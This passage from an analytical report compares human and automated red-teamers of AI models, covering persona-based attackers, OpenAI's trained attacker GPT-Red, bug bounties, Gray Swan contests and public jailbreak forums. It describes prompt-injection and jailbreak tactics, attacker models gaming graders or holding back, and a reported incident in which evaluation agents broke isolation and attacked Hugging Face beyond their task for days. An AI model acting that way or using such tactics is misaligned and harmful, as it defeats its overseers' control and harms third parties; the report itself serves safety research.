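The largest gain reported in the 2025 paper, 144.1%, came from one character, the historical revisionist. This character tended to set harmful requests in the past, an attack style that was already in RainbowPlus and worked well on GPT-4o. Much of the gain may therefore come from using that style more often. A model told to use it without playing a character might have done just as well, but neither paper tested this.

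The revisionist's advantage fell to 68% across the six models, and the two fixed ordinary users did slightly worse than no character. Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive makes attacks more successful and that details such as age, job and family make them more varied. They point out that the descriptions of the experts included motives, such as the strategist's wish to shape policy.

That would be important because it would mean that even a pretended motive helps. But the experts' descriptions also gave them relevant skills, so the comparison can't separate the effect of motive from that of skill. A better test would remove only the motive from the strategist's description, or add a motive, such as a grudge, to the yoga instructor's.

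Invented ordinary users produced the most varied attacks, but the main measure of variety was how rarely the attacks repeated one another's words. A hundred differently worded attacks can all exploit the same weakness, so this measure is a poor guide to how many different weaknesses the attacks cover.

### What practitioners wanted from the characters

The 2026 paper also describes a study of 11 people who evaluate and red team AI systems in industry. They attacked a model first by hand, then using fixed categories, and finally using characters they had written. The system rewrote requests in the voice of each character, and the participants could edit the results.

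All the participants found the approach productive, but many wanted the system to work out what a character was trying to achieve. One had created a journalist character and expected the attacks to reflect a journalist's aims, such as exposing wrongdoing or protecting sources, but the system mostly reworded the original request. Another thought that most of the attacks sounded like an outsider describing a group instead of a member speaking.

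This is a reasonable complaint about many role-played attackers. Someone who really wants to expose a company would ask for different things from someone who wants to embarrass it, and might not ask for anything on the tester's list. Rewriting a fixed list of requests in a journalist's voice leaves out the attacker's choice of what to ask for.

Participants who edited the attacks more had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who invented more attacker characters had fewer (−0.68). This suggests that working on a promising attack is more useful than inventing another attacker, but with only 11 participants, the idea is at best a good hypothesis.

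Playing someone else also seemed to make people bolder. One participant said that writing as "I" felt too close and that they "kept pulling back", whereas writing about a fictional person felt more like an experiment. Hired testers may have scruples that a criminal lacks, and a fictional role could help them set some aside.

### People and automated attackers on the same defences

The best comparison of human and automated attackers up to late 2025 comes from Nasr and colleagues, who were mainly trying to show that researchers tested their defences too gently. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

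Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. The contestants wrote prompt injections against AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email and calendars. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, and they beat every challenge.

The contest and an automated search shared 29 scenarios. In each one, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 tries at each. People as a group also needed fewer tries.

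But this compares one run of the search with a crowd, which can succeed through numbers alone even if most of its members are weak. Nasr and colleagues think the search would also have done better with several independent runs.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, which outperformed the other two people. Even this comparison is imperfect, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. Still, it suggests that in 2025 a very good contestant was roughly as effective as a decent automated attacker, and that a large group of people was much better than either.

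The contestants had chosen to enter and wanted to win, so they were more like bounty hunters than salaried testers. But the result doesn't show that wanting to win made them better attackers, because they also outnumbered the search by hundreds to one, and people may have been more inventive than the models of the time. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search found.

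### An attacker trained for the job

OpenAI had observed that automated attackers often repeated known tactics or came up with new ones that didn't work. In July 2026 the company described GPT-Red, a much stronger attacker that it had trained mainly for prompt injection.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker model and several defending models at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when its attack worked and followed the rules of the exercise. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and the attacker had to find others. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. Training it against several defenders encouraged it to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

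According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public prompt injection contest, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios differed from those used in training. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched people when it could submit only one attack and did better when it could practise on the target first.

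The 13% average success rate that Wallace and colleagues report for people is consistent with the 100% that Nasr and colleagues found, because Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any of their contestants broke it. The two studies also used different scenarios and targets.

GPT-Red had some advantages an ordinary outsider would lack. It had trained against a range of OpenAI's models, and its practice tool could show it the target's full response and the probabilities behind the target's choice of words. But the gap is so large that these advantages probably don't explain all of it. On well-defined prompt injection tasks, a good automated attacker now seems considerably more effective than a typical contestant.

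OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. The company gave GPT-Red a description of the agent, a simulation to practise on and three goals. GPT-Red achieved all three against the live agent: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

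### What training adds

Earlier comparisons of people did not show whether motivated attackers do better because they persist longer or because they achieve more with each attempt. Training seems to have improved GPT-Red in both ways. It practised on the target more often than GPT-5.5 did, and it had a higher success rate after the same number of practice attempts.

In another test, the two models tried to get a coding agent to leak data in ten tasks. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked. This looks like a difference in persistence, though each model had only three runs.

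OpenAI has argued that this kind of training closely resembles the way adaptive human attackers work, since they also try things, learn from the results and repeat what works. A person usually needs some motive to keep going through hundreds of failures, but a model can apparently get the same habits from a reward signal, whether or not it can be said to want anything. This is fairly strong evidence that an attacker doesn't need a personal stake to be persistent or effective at a task someone has set.

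GPT-Red is much weaker evidence about whether a model can choose its own goals. OpenAI's researchers chose its goals and usually exactly where its attack would go, such as one search result or the body of one email. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. An early version found a class of attack new to OpenAI, in which the injected text imitates the target's own reasoning, although another team discovered it at about the same time. But finding a new way to reach an assigned goal doesn't show that GPT-Red would notice when another goal would be more profitable.

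GPT-Red was also trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and afterwards only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections (those that arrive in the conversation itself) succeeded against that model. Yet the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6. These results are compatible because they concern different attacks, and they show why a developer shouldn't treat one automated attacker's failure as proof that a model is safe.

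### Refusals and half-hearted attacks

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write attacks. Feffer and colleagues' attacker model did so until they turned off its step-by-step reasoning. Large developers can avoid the problem by using models without this training. Nasr and colleagues used a model without safety training for one of their automated attacks, and Wallace and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which is meant to follow instructions without refusing, in some of their experiments.

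Outside testers often can't get such models from the leading companies. If they use an ordinary chatbot instead, it may refuse most often on the most dangerous subjects, which most need testing. A low attack success rate on weapons could mean either that the target is well defended or that the attacker model refused to try.

Testers can easily count open refusals, but they have more trouble detecting when a model agrees to attack and then writes a weak attack, because a half-hearted attempt looks much like a full effort that failed. Few researchers, if any, seem to have measured how often this happens.

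A developer could check whether an attacker model is holding back by planting weaknesses in a test system. Suppose ten involve insults and ten involve weapons. A helpful-only model finds eight of each, while the attacker finds eight of the insult weaknesses but only two of the weapons ones. The attacker clearly has the skill to find planted weaknesses, so reluctance probably explains its poor results on weapons. Testers with access to the attacker's reasoning could also read it for signs that it is holding back.

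Researchers have documented the opposite problem much better, in which an automated attacker can raise its score without finding a real weakness, much like the crowdworkers who reused a template to finish more conversations. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had to make a model say a particular phrase, and it learned that repeating a piece of text many times raised the score. This exploited the model's general tendency to echo text and showed little about the defence. Wallace and colleagues describe an attacker whose target had orders to avoid emojis and other symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic grader counted as a violation.

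Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to rule out successes that came from flaws in the scoring. Wallace and colleagues used automatic checks that gave no reward for invalid attacks, such as jailbreaks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked the target to translate it. These checks matter when comparing models with people, because a model can make far more attempts and so has many more chances to find a scoring flaw by accident.

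### When an assigned attacker chooses its own target

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they were meant to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had started with tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that their main motive was to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. It relied heavily on AI models to analyse the records, so some details of the agents' reasoning may be wrong. Nobody had assigned Hugging Face as a target, and the agents recognised that attacking it was outside their task, but they kept going for days. People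 might expect this of a motivated attacker more than of an assigned one, yet the agents' motive still came from the assignment. An assigned role can therefore produce a motive of its own, and the resulting attacks may be quite different from the ones the tester wanted to study.

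## What do bug bounties and prize contests add?

Bug bounties and prize contests attract attackers the developer didn't pick. These people join because they hear about the money and think the problem looks interesting or easy, and they choose how and when to attack. They therefore have more reasons of their own to attack the system than most hired testers do, although the developer still decides which findings earn a reward.

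### How a bounty for safeguards differs from one for software

Suppose an online shop has a bug that lets customers open each other's orders by changing a number in the web address. A researcher reports it, an engineer confirms it by opening a stranger's order, and the shop pays the researcher and fixes the code. Both sides can easily agree on whether the bug existed and whether the fix worked.

A jailbreak is harder to confirm and fix than an ordinary software bug. The model may answer a forbidden question once and then refuse ten times, its answer may be too vague to be useful, and a fix that stops one wording may not stop the next. OpenAI left such problems out of the bug bounty it launched in 2023. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company said they "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they aren't separate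 bugs that someone can directly fix.

Anthropic avoids this problem by paying only for methods that get detailed answers to its set of biological questions. It pays more for more detailed and accurate answers, which it judges by its own rubric and at its sole discretion. Most jailbreakers can't check such answers, so they have to trust the company's grading.

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for a different kind of finding. It pays mainly for failures of AI agents, such as a prompt injection that makes another person's agent leak that person's data. This kind of attack has to work at least half the time, which engineers can check fairly easily. But a criminal might be content with an attack that works one time in five. If ten people's agents read the same poisoned web page, such an attack has about an 89% chance of hijacking at least one of them.

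Developers can also choose who takes part. For a bounty in May 2025, Anthropic (2025) invited people from its earlier programme and asked other experienced red teamers to apply, explaining that it wanted to respond to submissions promptly. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released, but did not report in its announcement whether anyone found one. Bounty hunters screened this way are quite similar to contractors in skill and differ mainly in how they earn money.

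### Anthropic's invited bounty and open contest

In 2024 Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its prototype defence classifiers for a bounty, and 183 took an active part. In February 2025 it put an updated version online for a week in a contest open to anyone.

| | Invited bounty | Open contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
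| Defence | Prototype that refused too many harmless requests | Updated version with far fewer needless refusals |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Money on offer | Up to $15,000 | Nothing for two days, then prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Sharma and colleagues report that nobody passed all eight levels of the contest in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days. One of them, the two-person team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline universal jailbreak, which worked on the last question only after the attacker supplied parts of the answer. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

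Anthropic paid $20,000 for the universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first person to pass every level. It then gave the other two winners $25,000 between them, although they hadn't qualified for a prize, for a total of $55,000.

Four winners out of 339 participants may overstate how often people succeeded. The number who passed the first level was also 339, so the participant count apparently leaves out everyone who tried that level and failed.

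The invited experts attacked a prototype and the open crowd attacked an updated version, so the crowd's success doesn't show that it found what the experts had missed. The prototype blocked so many harmless requests that Anthropic couldn't have used it in a real product, and a defence that blocks more of everything is harder to get past. Sharma and colleagues say the updated version was about as robust, but they base this on automated tests with 10,000 generated attacks, which may not predict how well it withstands human attackers.

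They also explain why the contest was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and told contestants whether it was detailed enough, which a real attacker wouldn't know without trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and close any gap it found. But a real attacker could have continued for longer than a week.

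The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that a better grader would have changed the result of 0.26% of all submissions. It regraded the work of two people who had stopped one level short of the end, but neither moved up.

### Why neither test isolates motive

The two tests differed in almost everything that might affect the result, including the defence, questions, deadline, feedback and number of people. Both groups also had mixed motives. The invited bounty hunters could win money, but people who get good enough at jailbreaking to be invited probably enjoy it as well.

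The contest added prizes partway through, but the results don't show whether the money made a difference. For two days people took part without any prospect of payment, and nobody passed all eight levels. Anthropic announced the prizes on February 5, and four participants succeeded within the following week. However, nobody succeeded in the first days after the announcement, and by the sixth day contestants had learned a lot about the system. The prizes may have attracted the winners or kept them going, or the winners may have started on the first day for fun and needed that long. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have to say when each winner joined and how their effort changed after the announcement.

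Luck could also explain much of the difference, since no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours and one in 3,700 are not very different results.

Anthropic has since built a new generation of classifiers, which judge each answer together with the question it responds to. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on this system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk weakness and no universal jailbreak. This is a good result, but the testing involved less effort than either of the earlier tests. Anthropic doesn't say whether the testers were staff, contractors or bounty hunters, so the result provides little evidence about how these groups compare. The company has continued to run bounties, including one before it released Claude Fable 5.

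The same account reports that some methods that got past the older classifiers also confused the model, whose score on a test of advanced science fell from 74% to as low as 32%. A bounty hunter using such a method might satisfy a grader that looks for detail, even if the detailed instructions wouldn't work for a poisoner.

### The largest public contests

Contests without Anthropic's narrow focus on weapons have drawn far more attacks. In HackAPrompt, held in 2023, about 2,800 people wrote more than 600,000 prompts to make three language models disobey their instructions. In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, which opened in December 2024, contestants sent emails containing hidden instructions to a simulated AI assistant. The 839 participants submitted about 208,000 different attacks.

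Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run the largest contests since then. In its agent contest of March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 invented situations. For example, one model acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and contestants had to make it reveal another patient's record. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which some 62,000 (3.4%) worked.

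Contestants made every model misbehave in every way the organisers had listed, although only 3.4% of attempts succeeded. That is about 29 attempts per success on average, which a persistent person could make in an evening. The paper also reports a success rate of 12.7%, which is higher because it is measured per session instead of per attempt. Prompt injections hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. Gray Swan (2025) published per-attempt rates for each model, which ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%.

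In late 2025 the company held a smaller contest, with $40,000 in prizes, that covered only hidden prompt injections. Contestants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly all the scenarios, keep the user from noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

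The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped to analyse the results, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that contests are a better guide to real adversaries than fixed lists of attacks, because real adversaries keep adapting. That seems right, but unlike most real adversaries, these contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Gray Swan had also asked developers to switch off any separate filters, so the results show how easily the models themselves go wrong, and a complete product could be considerably safer.

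Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times. The largest so far, IPI Black, ran for three weeks until early November 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It used the software that agents actually run in. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from co-sponsor Reflection, calls it the most realistic contest yet. Gray Swan doesn't seem to have published the results.

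### How few people do most of the work

In the late 2025 contest, the 50 most active participants (11% of the total) made about 88% of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. Anthropic's crowdworkers showed much the same pattern, so a small core of very active people isn't unique to volunteers or contests.

The most valuable discoveries came from even fewer people. Dziemian and colleagues looked for attacks that worked in many situations with only slight changes, and found five groups of them. Four of the groups each came from a single person. The biggest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer that hired 20 of the 464 contestants at random would have had about a 4% chance of getting the person behind it.

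The best argument for opening a test to everybody is that the developer doesn't need to know in advance who is exceptional, because exceptional people identify themselves by winning. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. A recruiter looking for security experts would probably not have chosen a lawyer.

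Five people tied at the top of the 2025 agent contest with 924 different successes each, which suggests that they had nothing left to break. The ten leaders produced at least 14% of all the successes. They also won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, and Gray Swan invites its best contestants to join paid testing projects, so a contestant can later become a hired tester. If contestants do better than contractors, a developer may be able to hire the contestants, but it would need to check whether they work as hard for a wage.

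*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which skill varied widely. HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box set 11 challenges. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one. About 98% of those 217 solved the easiest challenge, but 34% solved the hardest. Among the 93 who solved fewer than ten challenges, 46 tried the hardest and one succeeded.

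Those people may have lacked skill, time or interest, and we can't tell which from the records. But 47 of the 93 never opened the hardest challenge, so the low success rate is partly due to people choosing not to try. A developer that sees few successes against its best defence should check how many people seriously attacked it.

### Whether contestants find new kinds of attack

Most successful contestants seem to have used known ideas. In Anthropic's open contest, these included role-play, disguising text with ciphers, and replacing harmful words with innocent ones. Bozdemir and colleagues likewise found that common tactics, such as putting a request in an unusual format, were enough for most of their challenges.

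Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks in their contest into 27 strategies. The most successful, inserting text that imitates the model's reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time. Contestants had already used it in the spring 2025 contest, and it resembles the class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red found. Telling the model not to think critically was the next most successful, followed by promises of reward and threats of punishment, both of which researchers had discussed long before.

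However, the sorting could have hidden new kinds of attack. Language models tagged the attacks and software grouped the tags into nearly 1,000 clusters, which another model reduced to a short list for people to check. An original attack tried by only a few contestants could easily have ended up in a broad category with thousands of ordinary ones. HackAPrompt's organisers did report one new technique, in which the attacker leaves the model too little room to add unwanted words to its answer.

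A known idea can still lead to a new finding. The most widely effective template in the late 2025 contest used the familiar trick of presenting the situation as a simulation, but in a version that worked on nine models. For a developer, learning that an old trick still works on a new product may be more urgent than learning about a clever trick that works once.

Successful attacks on the strongest models were the most informative. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Yet contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus and about 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest hid the models' names, but contestants could switch between models, and competing for successes gave them a reason to move to one that was easier to beat.

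### How payment steers the effort

Prize contestants aim for whatever wins, which may not be what the organisers intended. In the 2025 agent contest, software and AI models judged most entries, and contestants could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK AI Security Institute. Zou and colleagues still found entries that met only the letter of the rules. One task was to make an agent write in French against its instructions, and a contestant satisfied the judge by getting it to repeat "week-end" 100 times. Another task was to make an agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. A contestant instead persuaded the agent that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, so the higher price seemed fair.

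The crowdworkers who reused templates and the automated attackers that exploited their graders did similar things. A thief has no judge to fool, so would have no reason to do this. But a contest's rules can also push people towards useful work that a thief would skip. The 2025 contest ranked people by how many combinations of model and misbehaviour they had broken, and gave extra prizes for being first. This probably gave developers better coverage than thieves would have.

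Scope matters in the same way. Anthropic's bounty pays nothing for a method that works only on fraud, and Anthropic sends ordinary technical flaws to a separate reporting policy. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its Safety Bug Bounty, though it occasionally runs private bounties on subjects such as biological risk. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, puts the public programme's top reward at $7,500.

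OpenAI pays much more for flaws in its ordinary software. In 2025 it raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. In November 2026 it also raised the usual rewards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses for good reports and loyal researchers.

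| Programme | What it covers | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | Ordinary software flaws | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Hijacked agents and other abuse, but not jailbreaks | $7,500, according to Quinn |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal biological dangers | $35,000 |

So the $172,000 figure doesn't indicate what OpenAI would pay for a jailbreak. Someone equally good at finding jailbreaks and software flaws would usually earn more by looking for software flaws. The rewards for jailbreaks may also be too low to tempt someone who could profit from using one, although nobody knows how much that person could earn.

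The prize money is also uncertain. Gray Swan gave prizes to 161 people in the 2025 agent contest, about 8% of those who took part, and the most anyone won was $9,262 for a month of competition. Many of the rest must have had other reasons to keep going. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because agents take more technical skill to attack than chatbots did. The company's online community, which grew to about 15,000 people, hasn't shrunk, but Fredrikson said that keeping it engaged had taken a lot of work. If contestants leave as the work gets harder, contests could become less useful just as the defences improve, while a criminal who expects a large profit may have more reason to continue.

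Secrecy may keep other people out. Anthropic's bounty agreement forbids participants to reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Participants may say they took part, but they can't discuss the questions or the classifiers. Anthropic has a good reason for these rules, since a published jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. But a person who attacks models to impress others, or who believes the public should know about their flaws, would give up most of what they wanted from the attack. Nobody knows how many people the agreement deters, because those who never apply leave no record. Participants in the open contests give up less. Anthropic published the names of its four winners, and Gray Swan lists its best attackers on a public leaderboard, many of them under pseudonyms.

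## What do public jailbreak communities find?

Many people attack AI models in their own time, outside contests and bounty programs, and post what works on Reddit, Discord and other sites, where anyone can copy it. Nobody pays them, gives them a target or tells them when to stop. They are motivated attackers, though few of those who have talked to researchers seem to want to hurt anyone.

### Who takes part, and why

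For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems for a living) and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked on professional red teams, but most attacked models in their own time.

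Most participants jailbroke models for fun, and many were curious about what the models would do. One described getting "trapped for an hour or two" in something they hadn't meant to try. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the models' weaknesses in public. Attention was another motive. One participant had written a post about ChatGPT that about 100,000 people saw. Another hoped to get hired to jailbreak models.

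None of the 28 participants said they wanted to do harm. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to admit to anything illegal, but their recruitment method is a bigger limitation. They approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each one to suggest others. Someone planning a fraud has good reason to stay out of such discussions. The study is therefore good evidence that a community of harmless enthusiasts existed, but it reveals almost nothing about how many attackers are malicious.

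Ordinary users give similar reasons. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. Over a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. Entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information were about equally common reasons. The survey didn't list harm as an option, but respondents could write in other reasons, and one wrote that they were working on a book with a gory scene.

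Conviction is another motive. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) discusses people who use these tricks on social media accounts they suspect are AI models spreading propaganda, to get the accounts to reveal that they are AI.

### What the forums had produced by the end of 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and websites for swapping prompts. The prompts came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared about nine each. The most prolific account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days.

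These persistent authors produced at most about 18% of the collection (28 accounts with nine prompts each, out of 1,405 prompts). That is much less concentrated than in Gray Swan's contest of late 2025, where the 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts. But the first figure covers only the prompts people chose to post on a forum, not all their attempts, so an account with one post may belong to someone who made a thousand attempts.

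Shen and colleagues tested the most popular prompts and a sample of the less popular ones by combining them with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted at the time. They ran the tests on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free ChatGPT. The table shows the attack success rates for the first and last versions.

| Prompt added to the question | March 2023 version | November 2023 version |
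|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 41.6% |
| Popular jailbreaks, average | 68.5% | 10.3% |
| Popular jailbreaks, most effective | 99.8% | 47.7% |
| Less popular jailbreaks, average | 64.4% | 16.2% |
| Less popular jailbreaks, most effective | 100% | 86.7% |

The success rate without a jailbreak is high because the questions covered mild subjects, such as legal and financial advice, as well as crime. The March version answered 5% of plain questions about illegal activity and 52% when a popular jailbreak was added. A company could have learned a lot about its model's weaknesses in 2023 by reading Reddit. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days.

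By November, a typical popular jailbreak worked less well than asking the question plainly. The new version of OpenAI's model refused even simple sums when they came with some of the old jailbreaks, so OpenAI had apparently trained it to recognise them. Three less popular jailbreaks still worked more than 80% of the time.

### How a community searches

A jailbreak usually begins with one person's post. Other people try it, argue in the comments about whether it works, and post their own versions. JailbreakChat, a website that ran from 2023 to 2024, let users vote prompts up or down, so a newcomer could start with prompts that had worked for others.

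Shen and colleagues sorted their collection into 131 groups of similar prompts. About nine in ten of the groups were small, each shared by an average of two accounts over 42 days. The 11 large groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. People seem to copy and alter the prompts that work, while most others soon disappear.

One of Inie and colleagues' participants compared the process to improvised comedy, in which people keep playing with the same idea. Most interviewees had no system for recording what they had tried, and the community's knowledge was scattered across screenshots, chat groups and blog posts. So many people probably repeated one another's failures, which a well-run red team could avoid.

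Communities also have no fixed scope. One participant who came across a website that generated illustrated children's stories explained to others how to attack it, and they got it to produce pictures of beheadings. A red team hired by the company behind the underlying model might never have looked at that site, because somebody else had built it.

Jailbreak communities also have no end date, so when a developer blocks a jailbreak, people can alter it and try again. Shen and colleagues imitated this by automatically making small changes to the wording of blocked prompts. The success rate of the most effective prompt rose from 48% to as much as 86%, and it usually took fewer than ten versions to beat the original. A forum with a few hundred members could easily try that many in an evening.

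Most new jailbreaks seem to resemble old ones. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and tested it on jailbreaks from the following months. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, and retraining it weekly on its own predictions was enough to keep up. This is consistent with many small variations and few new ideas. However, about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the test were drawn at random, weighted by votes, from just 76 JailbreakChat prompts, so the same prompts were bound to recur.

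### The variety of tactics

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) studied what users typed to chatbots, so it didn't depend on what people chose to post. The researchers searched two public collections of conversations for messages that a moderation tool had flagged and that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They had GPT-4 list the tactics in each message, such as inventing a fictional setting or adding a disclaimer, and then grouped similar tactics. They did the same for attacks from other sources, including part of Shen and colleagues' collection and the attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers that Ganguli and colleagues described.

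| Source of the attacks | Prompts | Different tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.3 |
| Jailbreak forums | 666 | 510 | 6.6 |
| Three automated methods | about 400 each | 118 to 162 | 3.9 to 4.7 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 500 | 66 | 1.8 |

The total for chatbot users is high partly because there were so many prompts. Comparing the forums with the crowdworkers is fairer because the samples are similar in size. The forum prompts contained nearly eight times as many different tactics as the crowdworkers' prompts.

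Forum users, who attacked for their own reasons, produced more varied attacks than the paid crowdworkers, but motive is only one of several things that could explain the difference. The crowdworkers attacked older models, which probably took less effort to fool, and they could spread an attack over several turns. Forum users were trying to get past ChatGPT's refusals and had seen one another's work. They also posted their better attempts, while Anthropic's data included failed attacks.

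The researchers then gave the users' tactics to an AI attacker, which combined them in new ways. Against GPT-4, it found at least one working attack for 80% of the harmful requests, about the same as PAIR, an existing automated method (79%). It was better than PAIR at finding several different attacks for the same request. When the researchers allowed 30 tries and averaged the success rates for finding each number of different attacks from one to five, the new method scored 60% and PAIR 45%. So once a community's ideas are public, an assigned adversary can use them without sharing the community's motives.

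In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied a sample from 2.2 million conversations, including some from events at the hacking conference DEF CON. They found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, and concluded that people are "stuck" at a certain level of sophistication while models improve.

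I don't think their data can support that conclusion. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software rated the user's messages as toxic. This counts a user who swears at a chatbot as an attacker but misses one who politely disguises a question about poison as homework. Complexity is also a poor measure of danger. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks were about one and a half times as long as other prompts, but that longer jailbreaks were not significantly more effective.

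### What gets posted, and what doesn't

People post jailbreaks that worked and rarely mention the ones that didn't. Several of Inie and colleagues' participants regenerated a model's answer until they got one they liked. If someone generates a hundred answers and posts a genuine screenshot of the only success, readers can't tell that the attack failed 99% of the time.

Some reported successes may not be real. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* reproduces a widely shared screenshot in which an account with a Russian flag, posting about the war in Ukraine, seems to reveal that it is a language model. The paper labels the image unverified. Announcements by well-known jailbreakers, such as those Pliny the Liberator made about Claude Fable 5 in 2026, need the same caution.

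Researchers' own checks aren't fully reliable either, though hobbyists with screenshots usually have no tool for judging whether a jailbreak worked. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six such tools and found that they differed substantially in how well they matched human judgements, even when they used the same AI model as the judge.

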